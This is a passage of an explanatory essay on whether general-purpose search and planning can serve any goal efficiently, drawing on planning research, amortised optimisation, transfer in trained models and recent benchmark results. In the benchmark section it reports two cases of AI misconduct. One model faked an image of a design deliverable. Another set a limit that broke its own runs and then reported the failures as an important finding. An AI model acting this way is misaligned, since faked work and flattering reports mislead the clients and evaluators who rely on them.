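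| Load a parcel | The van and the parcel are at this depot | The parcel is in the van | The parcel is at this depot |
| Unload a parcel | The van is at this depot and the parcel is in it | The parcel is at this depot | The parcel is in the van |

The shortest plan has six actions: load parcel 1, drive to B, unload it, load parcel 2, drive back to A and unload it. This problem has only 18 possible states, so a program can check them all. A problem with ten depots and 20 parcels has more than six sextillion.

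No method is likely to be fast on every planning problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, a class that includes all of NP.

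This result, like the hardness of 3-SAT, concerns the worst case. Bylander also found some easy cases. For example, if no action makes a fact false or requires one to be false, a program can find a plan in polynomial time whenever one exists.

### Making a heuristic by ignoring what actions undo

Many of the best general planners estimate the distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions never make anything false. The planner solves this relaxed problem from the current state and uses the number of actions in the solution as its estimate. In a relaxed delivery problem, for example, a van that drives from depot A to depot B is then at both depots, because the planner ignores the fact that the van has left A.

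The planner can solve the relaxed problem in rounds, each time adding every fact that some available action makes true:

1. At the start, the van and parcel 1 are at A, and parcel 2 is at B.
2. The first round adds "the van is at B" and "parcel 1 is in the van".
3. The second round adds "parcel 1 is at B" and "parcel 2 is in the van".
4. The third round adds "parcel 2 is at A", so both goal facts are now true.

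The planner then works backwards from the goal facts, choosing an action that produces each one, then actions that produce their preconditions, and so on. This gives five actions: load parcel 1, drive to B, unload parcel 1, load parcel 2 and unload parcel 2. The real plan needs a sixth because the van has to drive back.

Facts only accumulate in a relaxed problem, so there can't be more rounds than facts. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, but planners usually accept one that may be slightly longer than the shortest. Hoffmann's planner, FF, constructs such a plan in polynomial time for every state it evaluates.

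The table shows the estimates along the real plan, assuming that the planner finds the shortest relaxed plan each time.

| Latest action | Estimated actions remaining | Actual actions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 |
| Load parcel 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Drive to B | 4 | 4 |
| Unload parcel 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Load parcel 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drive to A | 1 | 1 |
| Unload parcel 2 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the van can either load parcel 1 or drive to B empty. Loading lowers the estimate to 4, while driving empty leaves it at 5, so the planner loads the parcel. After that, no single action lowers the estimate, so FF searches further ahead until it finds a state with a lower one, which here takes two steps. No one has to supply guidance specific to vans. If the goal changes, FF runs the same calculation with the new goal facts.

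The estimate can be misleading for some goals and accurate for others in the same domain. Suppose there is a third depot, C, the van has fuel for only two trips, and parcel 1 is in the van at A. If the goal is just to deliver the parcel to B, the estimate is 1 after driving to B and 2 after driving to C, so the planner correctly ranks B first.

Now suppose the van must also finish at C. After driving to B, the relaxed plan is to unload the parcel and drive to C, for an estimate of 2. After driving to C, the relaxed plan is to drive to B and unload. This estimate is also 2, because the relaxed problem still treats the van as being at C after it drives to B. In the real problem, the van would be stranded at B without fuel, so the estimate is the same for the right move and for one that makes the goal impossible.

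Planners can also extract landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the original problem, parcel 1 can't reach B without first being in the van, so "parcel 1 is in the van" is a landmark. To test whether a fact is a landmark, a planner removes all the actions that produce it. If even the relaxed problem then has no solution, the fact is a landmark. The number of landmarks left to reach is another estimate, and the widely used planner LAMA combines it with relaxed plans.

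### Whether relaxation can serve any goal

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that relaxation is a general procedure that can generate the specialised heuristics efficient search needs. He was answering the objection to general-purpose search that an agent would seem to need new heuristics whenever its task changed. He pointed out that people often do a decent job of tasks they have never done before, and used relaxation to explain how this is possible.

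One of Wentworth's examples is a trip to the grocery store. The trip has to fit into the shopper's calendar, the car needs enough gas, and the frozen food must not melt. The shopper can first ignore everything except the calendar and choose a free hour, then consider the other constraints. Similarly, someone who ignores the walls of a maze can use the straight-line distance to the exit as a heuristic. Wentworth also argued that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. He did not claim that a general-purpose search could solve every problem, or even every problem with a short description.

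This argument shows that each new goal doesn't need a new human designer. But a procedure that produces a heuristic for every goal may still produce useless heuristics for some goals. Relaxation fails when most of the difficulty comes from what it ignores. Suppose each switch on a board starts unset, and the only actions are to set an unset switch on or off, after which it is no longer unset. The goal is to satisfy a list of either-or conditions. In the relaxed problem, a switch stays unset after the agent sets it, so the agent can set it both on and off. The agent can then satisfy every condition, even if the conditions contradict each other.

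Hoffmann investigated how often relaxation works by analysing 30 domains that planning researchers commonly used as tests. He assumed that the planner's estimate was always the length of the shortest relaxed plan.

- In 24 domains, there were no undetected dead ends, meaning states from which the goal is impossible but the relaxed problem still has a solution.
- In 13 of these, there were also no local minima, which are places where every way forward raises the estimate.
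- In 12 domains, FF could always find a lower estimate within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem was. Its search would therefore take polynomial time.

FF's actual estimates were nearly as good in most of the domains Hoffmann tested. *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (Hoffmann, 2011) later introduced a way to recognise some of these favourable domains automatically.

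A simpler heuristic, counting the goal facts that are not yet true, also guarantees progress within a fixed number of steps in the same 12 domains, but that number can be much larger. In a standard delivery domain, a planner may have to look 12 steps ahead with this count and at most two with relaxed plans. If each state has ten available actions, there are about a trillion sequences of 12 actions and 100 sequences of two.

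Relaxation can badly underestimate the number of moves a problem needs, as it does in the Tower of Hanoi. In the relaxed problem, a disc that moves also stays in its old place, so it never has to move again to restore the stack. With 64 discs, the relaxed plan moves each disc once, so the estimate is 64 moves when the puzzle actually takes 18 quintillion.

Hoffmann's results are good evidence that one procedure can guide a search well in many domains. They are weaker evidence about goals in general, because researchers chose these domains and nearly half involve transporting things.

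### Easy facts and difficult combinations

Problems within a single domain can also vary greatly in difficulty depending on the goal. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner traced much of this variation to how many facts an agent must track together.

Iterated Width is a search that explores states in order of their distance from the start, like an ordinary breadth-first search, but discards any state that isn't new enough. The first pass keeps only states that make some fact true for the first time in the search. The second pass also keeps states that make some pair of facts true together for the first time. The third pass does the same for sets of three facts, and so on until the search reaches the goal. With 100 possible facts, the first pass keeps at most about 100 states and the second at most about 5,000, while there could be as many as 2^100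 states in total.

The width of a problem is the smallest number *w* for which there is a sequence of sets, each containing at most *w* facts, that meets two conditions. Every shortest plan for reaching one set can be extended by one action into a shortest plan for the next, and every shortest plan for the last set is also a shortest plan for the goal. If such a sequence exists, pass *w* is guaranteed to find a shortest plan, and the computation grows roughly as the number of facts to the power *w*.

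Song, Umboh and colleagues give an example in *Computing Planning Width* in which block A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to put C on A. The last stepping stone before the goal has to be the pair "holding C, with nothing on A". "Holding C" alone would not work, because one of the shortest ways to pick up C puts B on A, where it blocks C.

Lipovetzky and Geffner split the goals of test problems from 37 domains into 37,921 single-fact goals. On average across the domains, the first pass was enough for 37% of these goals, the second for another 51%, and less than 12% needed more. Iterated Width solved 91% of the goals, compared with 23% for ordinary breadth-first search and 92% for a search guided by a relaxation heuristic. These last three figures are less impressive than they look, because more than half of the goals came from one very easy domain.

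Iterated Width uses the goal only as a stopping condition, so the search doesn't have to change when the goal does. If the second pass continued until it ran out of new pairs, it would find a plan for every single-fact goal of width 1 or 2. In these domains, a search that barely depends on its goal is therefore efficient for most simple goals.

However, most practical goals combine several facts, so Lipovetzky and Geffner adapted their method to achieve one more goal fact at a time without having to undo the earlier ones. In a domain that combines deliveries with stacking, this version solved 21 of 22 problems, while the relaxation-guided search solved 11. Both solved all 50 problems in the blocks world, but the adapted method's plans averaged 48 steps, compared with 123 for the relaxation-guided search.

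It failed when the parts of the goal interfered with each other in ways that no later action could repair. In NoMystery, a delivery domain with limited fuel, the second pass was enough for every single-fact goal, but the step-by-step version solved none of the 20 full problems. There may be enough fuel to deliver any one of the parcels but only one route that delivers them all. In Floortile, robots paint a pattern on a floor and can't stand on painted tiles. The first pass could find a way to paint almost any single tile, but neither method solved any of the 20 full problems.

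Extra passes can overcome such interactions in principle, but the computation required rises steeply. With 100 facts, there are about 75 million sets of five and 17 trillion sets of ten. There is also no generally efficient way to know in advance how many passes a goal will need. Song and colleagues proved that deciding whether a problem's width is below a given number is itself PSPACE-complete. In *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, Bonet and Geffner observe that researchers had no good explanation for why so many single-fact goals have a small width. They connect these small widths to the existence of simple general strategies that work for every problem in a domain.

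### General planners and specialists

The International Planning Competition of 2002 compared fully automatic planners with ones whose designers could write rules for each domain. Long and Fox (2003), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report these results for the leading entries:

| Planner | Guidance | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | Hand-written rules | 894 | 894 |
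| SHOP2 | Hand-written rules | 904 | 899 |
| TALPlanner | Hand-written rules | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | Automatic | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | Automatic | 508 | 331 |
| FF | Automatic | 284 | 237 |

The planners with hand-written rules solved nearly all their problems, even though these included larger ones intended only for them. FF, an automatic planner, tried 76 of those larger problems and solved 70, so the automatic planners were not always far behind.

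These results leave out the work of writing the rules, so they don't give the true overhead of generality. The designers had about two months to study each domain and to write and test rules for it. Long and Fox wanted to measure this effort but found no useful way to do it. One competitor said the results would have been much worse with less preparation time.

The gap was widest in a set of satellite problems with an unusual kind of objective. The satellites had to finish by pointing at particular targets, but the competition scored each plan by how much data they collected along the way. FF achieved the pointing goals with short plans and collected no data. MIPS collected a little after some careful adjustments, and TLPlan and SHOP2 collected much more. FF's heuristic measured the distance to the goal facts, and collecting data did not reduce that distance. A general planner may therefore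 accept an objective without getting any guidance from it.

Some puzzles are hard for general planners because an early mistake can be impossible to undo. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a maze but can't pull them, so one push can make a level unsolvable. Scorpion Maidu, which won the main 2023 competition for planners that may return any valid plan, solved 22 of 45 Sokoban problems in a later test, and LAMA solved 21.

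Rubik's Cube has no dead ends, but correcting one piece usually disturbs others, because each turn moves eight pieces. In the relaxed problem, those pieces count as being in both their old and new places, so the estimate mostly ignores this difficulty. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, all within 20 turns of the solution. Specialist programs can solve a scrambled cube almost instantly, using tables of distances that their designers computed for this puzzle. Such a program can also reach any other complete arrangement by relabelling the pieces. It can't handle a goal that specifies only part of the cube, such as a pattern on one face, because that needs a different calculation.

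### Language models as planners

Language models are now another kind of general planner. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several on 360 new problems from eight domains. Each model received the formal description and had one attempt to write a complete plan without tools. A separate program checked the plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. The last column shows how Gemini 3.1 Pro performed when random strings replaced all meaningful names in the descriptions.

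| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
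| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the conventional planners. Language models had improved very quickly, as GPT-3.5 had solved none of the problems and GPT-4.1 only 20. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so these scores understate what language models can do now.

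The models and the planners had very different strengths. Using the better of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu in each domain would have solved 279 problems, many more than either solved alone. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggested a similar design in 1970, in which a general problem solver switches between more specialised methods. Another way to combine the two is to have a language model write a heuristic or a strategy as a program, as in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025).

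Generality required a lot of computation. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy, even when they solved as many problems. Conventional planners also remained far better at finding the shortest possible plan.

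The models' written reasoning combined general methods with strategies for particular domains. In the blocks world, Gemini often used the well-known strategy of moving every block to the table first. It recognised some domains even with random names, for instance identifying Sokoban from the pattern of the pushing actions. Recognition can't explain all of its success, because it never identified four of the eight domains and still solved nearly as many problems in them as before the renaming.

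Replacing the names in a problem description with random ones does not change the problem's logic and has no effect on a planner that computes its heuristics from the description. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. Part of the models' planning ability depended on what they had learned about things with familiar names.

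## Skill learned for one objective that does not carry over

A planner that derives its own heuristics has to recalculate them for every state it examines and every new problem. An agent that often faces similar problems can avoid much of this work by learning from earlier solutions. But what it learns usually depends on the objective it had at the time, so it may have to do the work again when the objective changes.

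### Working out an answer or recalling one

Millidge calls the two approaches direct and amortised optimisation in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. In direct optimisation, the agent searches for the best action when a situation arises, as a chess program does when it explores possible continuations before each move. In amortised optimisation, training on many problems and their solutions produces a function that maps a problem directly to an answer. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the computation spent on training is spread over all the uses.

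One reader of the essay suggested writing the amortised approach roughly as

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(y, f_{\phi}(x))\right]$$

Here *x* is a problem, *y* is a good solution to it, and *f* is a function with adjustable numbers φ. *L* measures how far *f*(*x*) is from *y*, and 𝔼 averages over the training problems. Once training has found the best numbers φ*, the agent answers a new problem by calculating *f*(*x*) with them. The objective *U* determines which solutions count as good during training, but the agent doesn't use it when answering a new problem. A direct optimiser, which chooses the action with the highest *U(M(a))*, uses the objective in every decision.

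Amortising search saves computation only if the objective lasts long enough. Suppose a search takes a million steps of computation per decision, while a trained function takes 1,000 steps per decision and 10 billion steps to train. The trained function uses less computation overall after about 10,000 decisions. If the objective changes every 1,000 decisions and the agent has to retrain each time, amortising takes ten times as much computation as searching.

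Another reader gave an example from language models. A developer can have a model write many answers, score them with a second model, and pick the highest-scoring one. Or the developer can train the first model until its first answer usually scores well, so that each later answer takes much less compute. If the developer then replaces the scoring model, the first method adapts immediately, but the trained model needs more training.

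Many strong systems combine the two approaches. The Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves, using trained networks to guide which moves it considers and to estimate who is winning. If the rules for winning changed, the search procedure could stay the same, but the networks' outputs would be wrong. Millidge thinks people also combine the two, acting mostly from habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important. He also sees a basic form of direct optimisation in language models that write out their reasoning before answering.

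### A grid with two exits

A grid of 15 squares with an exit in each top corner shows how a learned skill can fail to carry over. The agent moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. Its first objective gives 10 points for reaching the west exit and subtracts 1 point per step. The east exit counts as an ordinary square. The table shows the value function for this objective, the total the agent can still earn from each square.

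| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | West exit | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 (east exit) |
| Middle row | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Bottom row | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The agent can learn these numbers by wandering around, starting with very low estimates. After each move, it adds the points from the move to its estimate for the new square. If the total is higher than its estimate for the old square, it raises that estimate to match. The first time it reaches the west exit, it learns that the square it came from is worth 10 − 1 = 9. When it next enters that square from a third one, it learns that the third is worth 9 − 1 = 8. Correct values spread back from the exit in this way until they cover the grid. The agent then no longer needs to search, because it can move to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

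Now suppose the 10 points are at the east exit instead. The agent is in column 4 of the middle row, two steps from its new goal, but it still uses its old value function. The squares above it and to its left both have a value of 7, and it happens to choose the one above. It is now next to the east exit. But that exit has a value of 6 and the square on the other side has a value of 8, so the agent turns away and walks to the west exit. It finishes with −4 points, when it could have had 8.

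The map of the grid is as accurate as before, so an agent that plans with it can work backwards from the east exit and calculate the right values for all 15 squares in one sweep. Some of the old skill is also still useful, since moving up from the lower rows brings the agent closer to either exit. How much of a learned skill carries over therefore depends on how similar the best actions are under the old and new objectives.

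### Why exchangeable goals might be expensive

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge argues that an agent has to give up several kinds of efficiency to be able to switch goals. It must learn and store information that is useless for its present goal, in case another goal requires it. It can't adapt its methods to the present problem's structure, or turn plans it often repeats into habits, if doing so would make it worse at other tasks. A network trained only to earn one reward avoids these inefficiencies, but it may never learn facts irrelevant to that reward, and it can't recover them later.

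Millidge concludes that complete separation of goals from skills lies at one end of a tradeoff, with both humans and neural networks somewhere in the middle. In his view, complete separation is neither the default to expect nor an ideal to aim for. He thinks the slope of the tradeoff will determine whether the future contains a few very general AI systems or a huge number of specialised ones.

The argument gives good reasons to expect some loss of efficiency but no estimate of its size, and it is strongest for agents with few goals. Millidge himself describes specialising as a good tradeoff for an agent with one task or a small range of similar ones. With many goals, specialising can become the less efficient choice. There are 44 possible moves on the grid, counting each direction separately. An agent without a map could store a rating of each move for reaching one destination, but it would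 need up to 660 ratings to cover all 15 destinations. A map of where each move leads has 44 entries and works for every destination, although the agent then has to spend time planning.

A trained function can also cover many goals if it takes the goal as part of its input. One commenter on the essay suggests that language models are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, which includes most goals a human might have. If so, a model's skill is tied to a very wide family of goals rather than a single one.

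Other commenters object that none of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which concerns which agents are possible or could be designed. One points out that under the thesis, intelligence and goals *need not* be tied together, though they still could be in a particular system. Millidge accepts that "orthogonality" is a poor name for his subject and suggests "well factoredness".

The commenters are right about the thesis, but their reply doesn't help the popular argument. That argument starts from a planner with a replaceable objective, and Millidge argues that the most efficient agents probably won't be built that way.

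His argument may also bear on which goals are easy to give an AI. One commenter infers that a game-playing agent would be easy to turn toward seeking power and hard to turn toward pleasant chat, and that the opposite would be true of a chatbot. On this view, alignment could become harder as developers move from chatbots to agents trained for long-term planning. This is speculative, but it follows naturally if learned skills are what make a goal easy to pursue.

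### An older debate about evolved minds

Psychologists had already debated whether efficient minds must be made of specialised parts. In "Origins of Domain Specificity" (1994), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave three reasons why evolution could not have produced a mind that relies only on general-purpose mechanisms.

Their first reason was that there is no general criterion of success that such a mind could use. Natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, but nobody can observe that result when choosing what to eat. People need standards they can apply at the time, and these differ between problems such as choosing food and choosing a mate.

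The second reason was that some important relationships become visible only over many generations. For example, children of close relatives are more likely to have certain inherited diseases, but a person could hardly learn this from experience in time to choose a partner. The third was that a mind with no built-in assumptions would have too many possible plans to compare. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that the mind must contain many special-purpose mechanisms, each with its own standards and assumptions.

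The first reason shows that a mind needs many objectives, which is a weaker conclusion than the one they drew, because one planner might be able to serve them all. The second reason is a strong argument for built-in knowledge, since reproductive success is an extremely sparse reward. The third is the usual objection to search without heuristics, and it is weaker if the mind can derive heuristics from its understanding of a problem.

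The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had popularised the idea of specialised mental modules, rejected the argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He thought that producing true beliefs could serve as a general standard of success for cognition. Someone who knows the truth about food and about potential mates can use the same reasoning to get what they want from either. Fodor pointed out that a general mechanism could use innate knowledge, so the need for such knowledge doesn't prove that there are separate mechanisms. But he didn't claim to know how general reasoning could be efficient. He considered it a deep mystery how any computer could find the relevant facts among all its stored information without examining every item.

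In "The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning" (2005), Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald argued that evolution gave people a set of motives, and that general intelligence, working memory and learning help people satisfy those motives in new situations. People have satisfied hunger, for instance, by hunting, farming and shopping in supermarkets, and evolution could not have prepared a special mechanism for supermarkets.

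This resembles a planner whose objective can be swapped, and human adaptability is good evidence that such a planner can work. But human motives are few compared with all possible goals, and they evolved together with the abilities that serve them. Human adaptability therefore shows that one mind can pursue a wide range of goals fairly efficiently, but it doesn't show how well that mind would pursue goals very different from human ones.

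### Whether training on checkable tasks improves other skills

Language models offer a more direct test. If the skill they gain from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks were closely tied to those tasks, they would improve little at anything else.

In "Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?" (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics and found that the training method had a large effect on transfer. Versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other areas, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities.

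Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning across six areas in "Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective" (2025). Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text models first learn from, improved easily with reinforcement learning on problems from other areas. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only with training on problems of the same kind. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches widely useful habits, such as checking intermediate steps, but these help only where a model already has the necessary knowledge.

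Transfer can also fail between tasks that look almost identical. In Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding problems, practice on networks with two branches didn't help on networks with ten.

Newer and larger models can transfer skills to tasks less similar to those they were trained on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even in tasks for which it had no explicit training. On a test with a simulated two-arm robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. A general system can therefore sometimes outperform specialized ones, although its training may have included a lot of indirectly relevant material.

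### Excellent at mathematics, much weaker at freelance work

Even so, current models' abilities are very uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with answers that a program can check. In Anthropic's November 2026 results, the same model scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and judge whether a client would find it at least as good.

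The two tests differ in many ways besides whether their answers can be checked, so they don't establish that training on checkable answers produces skills that fail to carry over to objectives that depend on human judgment.

Project length doesn't explain the low scores, although the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared projects by how long they had taken people and found that AI agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some jobs within minutes that would take a person hours.

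File formats and software are a better explanation. The projects involve 72 file types, including 3D models, video and audio. In the original *Remote Labor Index* (2025) study, 17.6% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. Many failures happened because agents could not check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development. Newer agents are much better at using software, but the Center for AI Safety still considered computer use one of the weakest skills of the models it tested in 2026.

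A model's score can also depend heavily on how evaluators run the test. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires agents to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra using OpenAI's own setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the same model using the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

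The index is also all-or-nothing. If a project had 20 independent requirements and an agent met each one 92.5% of the time, it would meet all 20 in only 21% of projects. Real results are consistent with this kind of effect. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that employees of their research organisation, Epoch AI, do regularly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission.

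Whether a program can check the answers doesn't predict scores very well. GPT-6 Astra solved only 57.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where automatic tests check work done through a computer's command line. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on Epoch's combined index for mathematics but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's combined index for software engineering.

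Some evidence does suggest that the kind of objective matters. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

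An agent that can't recognise bad work has trouble improving it, however good its search is. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about the overall success rate of earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the work of a newer model, GPT-5.5, while humans accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. The Center blames the judge's errors mainly on its poor use of software, so even this result doesn't clearly separate the effect of changing the objective from the effect of poor tool use.

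In Anthropic's results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score, so low scores on such work can be improved. But Mowshowitz notes that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still scored higher than Fable 5.2 on two other tests of professional work, both of which use a judge to rate the finished product.

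## Learning new heuristics for each new objective

A skill that an agent learned for one objective may be useless for the next, but the agent can use the same procedure to learn a new skill. Generality could then come from this fixed procedure, which takes an objective and builds a specialist for it. Its efficiency depends on the resources needed to build each new specialist.

### One algorithm for three games

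A clear early example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game but no advice on how to play well. Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the final result. It plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search chooses and how the games end. As the network improves, the search finds better moves for it to learn from.

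The search and nearly all the settings were the same for the three games, but each game had its own network, which started from random play and trained on 5,064 of Google's AI chips. The chip-hours in the table are the number of chips multiplied by the training time.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Chip-hours | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 46,000 | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
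| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 61,000 | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 172,000 | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs for chess and shogi, each relied on methods designed for its own game. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong at these games.

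However, only the training procedure is general. None of the 44 million games of chess helped with shogi. Training for chess also took as much chip time as choosing about 680,000 moves at the match's pace of one minute per move. And board games suit this method unusually well, because the program can simulate every move perfectly and score every finished game immediately.

### Searching through all programs

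In 1973, Leonid Levin described a procedure that takes the same idea to its theoretical extreme, for objectives with a quick test of whether an answer is correct. Levin's universal search runs all possible programs in parallel, tests their outputs, and stops at the first correct answer. Shorter programs get more time: a program of *l* bits gets a fraction 2^(−*l*) of the total.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple variant that puts the programs in a list. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the tenth gets one step in 1,024.

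If a program *p* of length *l(p)* can solve problem *x*, universal search takes at most

$$2^{l(p)} \cdot t_p^{+}(x)$$

steps, where $t_p^{+}(x)$ is the time that *p* needs to produce its answer plus the time needed to check it. This holds for every *p*, including the best specialist. The factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so if any program solves a class of problems in polynomial time, universal search does too. For objectives with answers that are quick to check, one fixed procedure is therefore efficient whenever some specialist is, at least by the definition of efficiency that complexity theorists use.

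In practice, universal search's generality adds an enormous overhead. For a program of 100 bits, about as long as 12 characters of text, the overhead is a factor of 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If that program takes a microsecond to find and check its answer, universal search could take 40 quadrillion years.

Hutter found a way to reduce the factor to 5. His algorithm spends 10% of its time listing mathematical proofs, looking for ones that show that some program solves the problem within a certain time. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits, and 80% running the program with the best limit found so far. Its total time is at most

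$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $t_p(x)$ is the proven time limit for program *p*, and $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate that limit. The numbers $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on the size of the problem, but they are gigantic. If the program and the formula for its time limit are 100 bits each, $d_p$ is 40 × 2^200, or about 6 × 10^61. $c_p$ grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and even a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, would make it roughly 10^309 steps. For large enough problems, the terms containing them become negligible compared with the first term, but nobody will ever have problems that large.

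A better schedule can't remove most of Levin's factor if the search learns only from scores. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the work such a search needs in the worst case grows at least exponentially with the length of the shortest program that succeeds. It also proves, for all-or-nothing scores, that building knowledge into the search reduces the remaining work by at most a factor of two per bit. If a designer could supply 80 of the 100 bits, the search would still have about a million possibilities to go through. A practical procedure therefore has to get most of its bits from a source other than trial and error.

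### Choosing or writing a specialist

One way to do this is to choose among existing specialized solvers. Solvers for lists of either-or conditions, like those in 3-SAT, differ greatly in which lists they solve quickly. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that predicts how well each available solver will do on a new list and runs a promising one. An early version won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 competition for such solvers. Choosing among 16 solvers takes only four bits of information. But the method needs a sample of typical problems to learn from, and it can't help with a list that none of its solvers can solve.

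Language models can write new specialist heuristics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which repeatedly shows a language model some of the best programs so far and prompts it to write a better one. A separate program scores each attempt, and FunSearch keeps the attempts that run correctly for later rounds. The researchers applied it to the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three being in a line. In eight dimensions there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, and FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

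This took about a million samples from the language model. A blind search through a million programs would cover only programs about 20 bits long, which is less than three characters of text. So most of the information in the successful program must have come from the model's knowledge of code, the partial program that the researchers supplied, and feedback from earlier scores.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more powerful system of this kind. A year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, which had previously taken people months. It also reported a 10.4% improvement to a logistics company's already heavily optimised delivery routes. These examples show how varied the objectives can be, but they don't show how often the method fails, because Google DeepMind chose its most significant successes.

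### Heuristics written for planning problems

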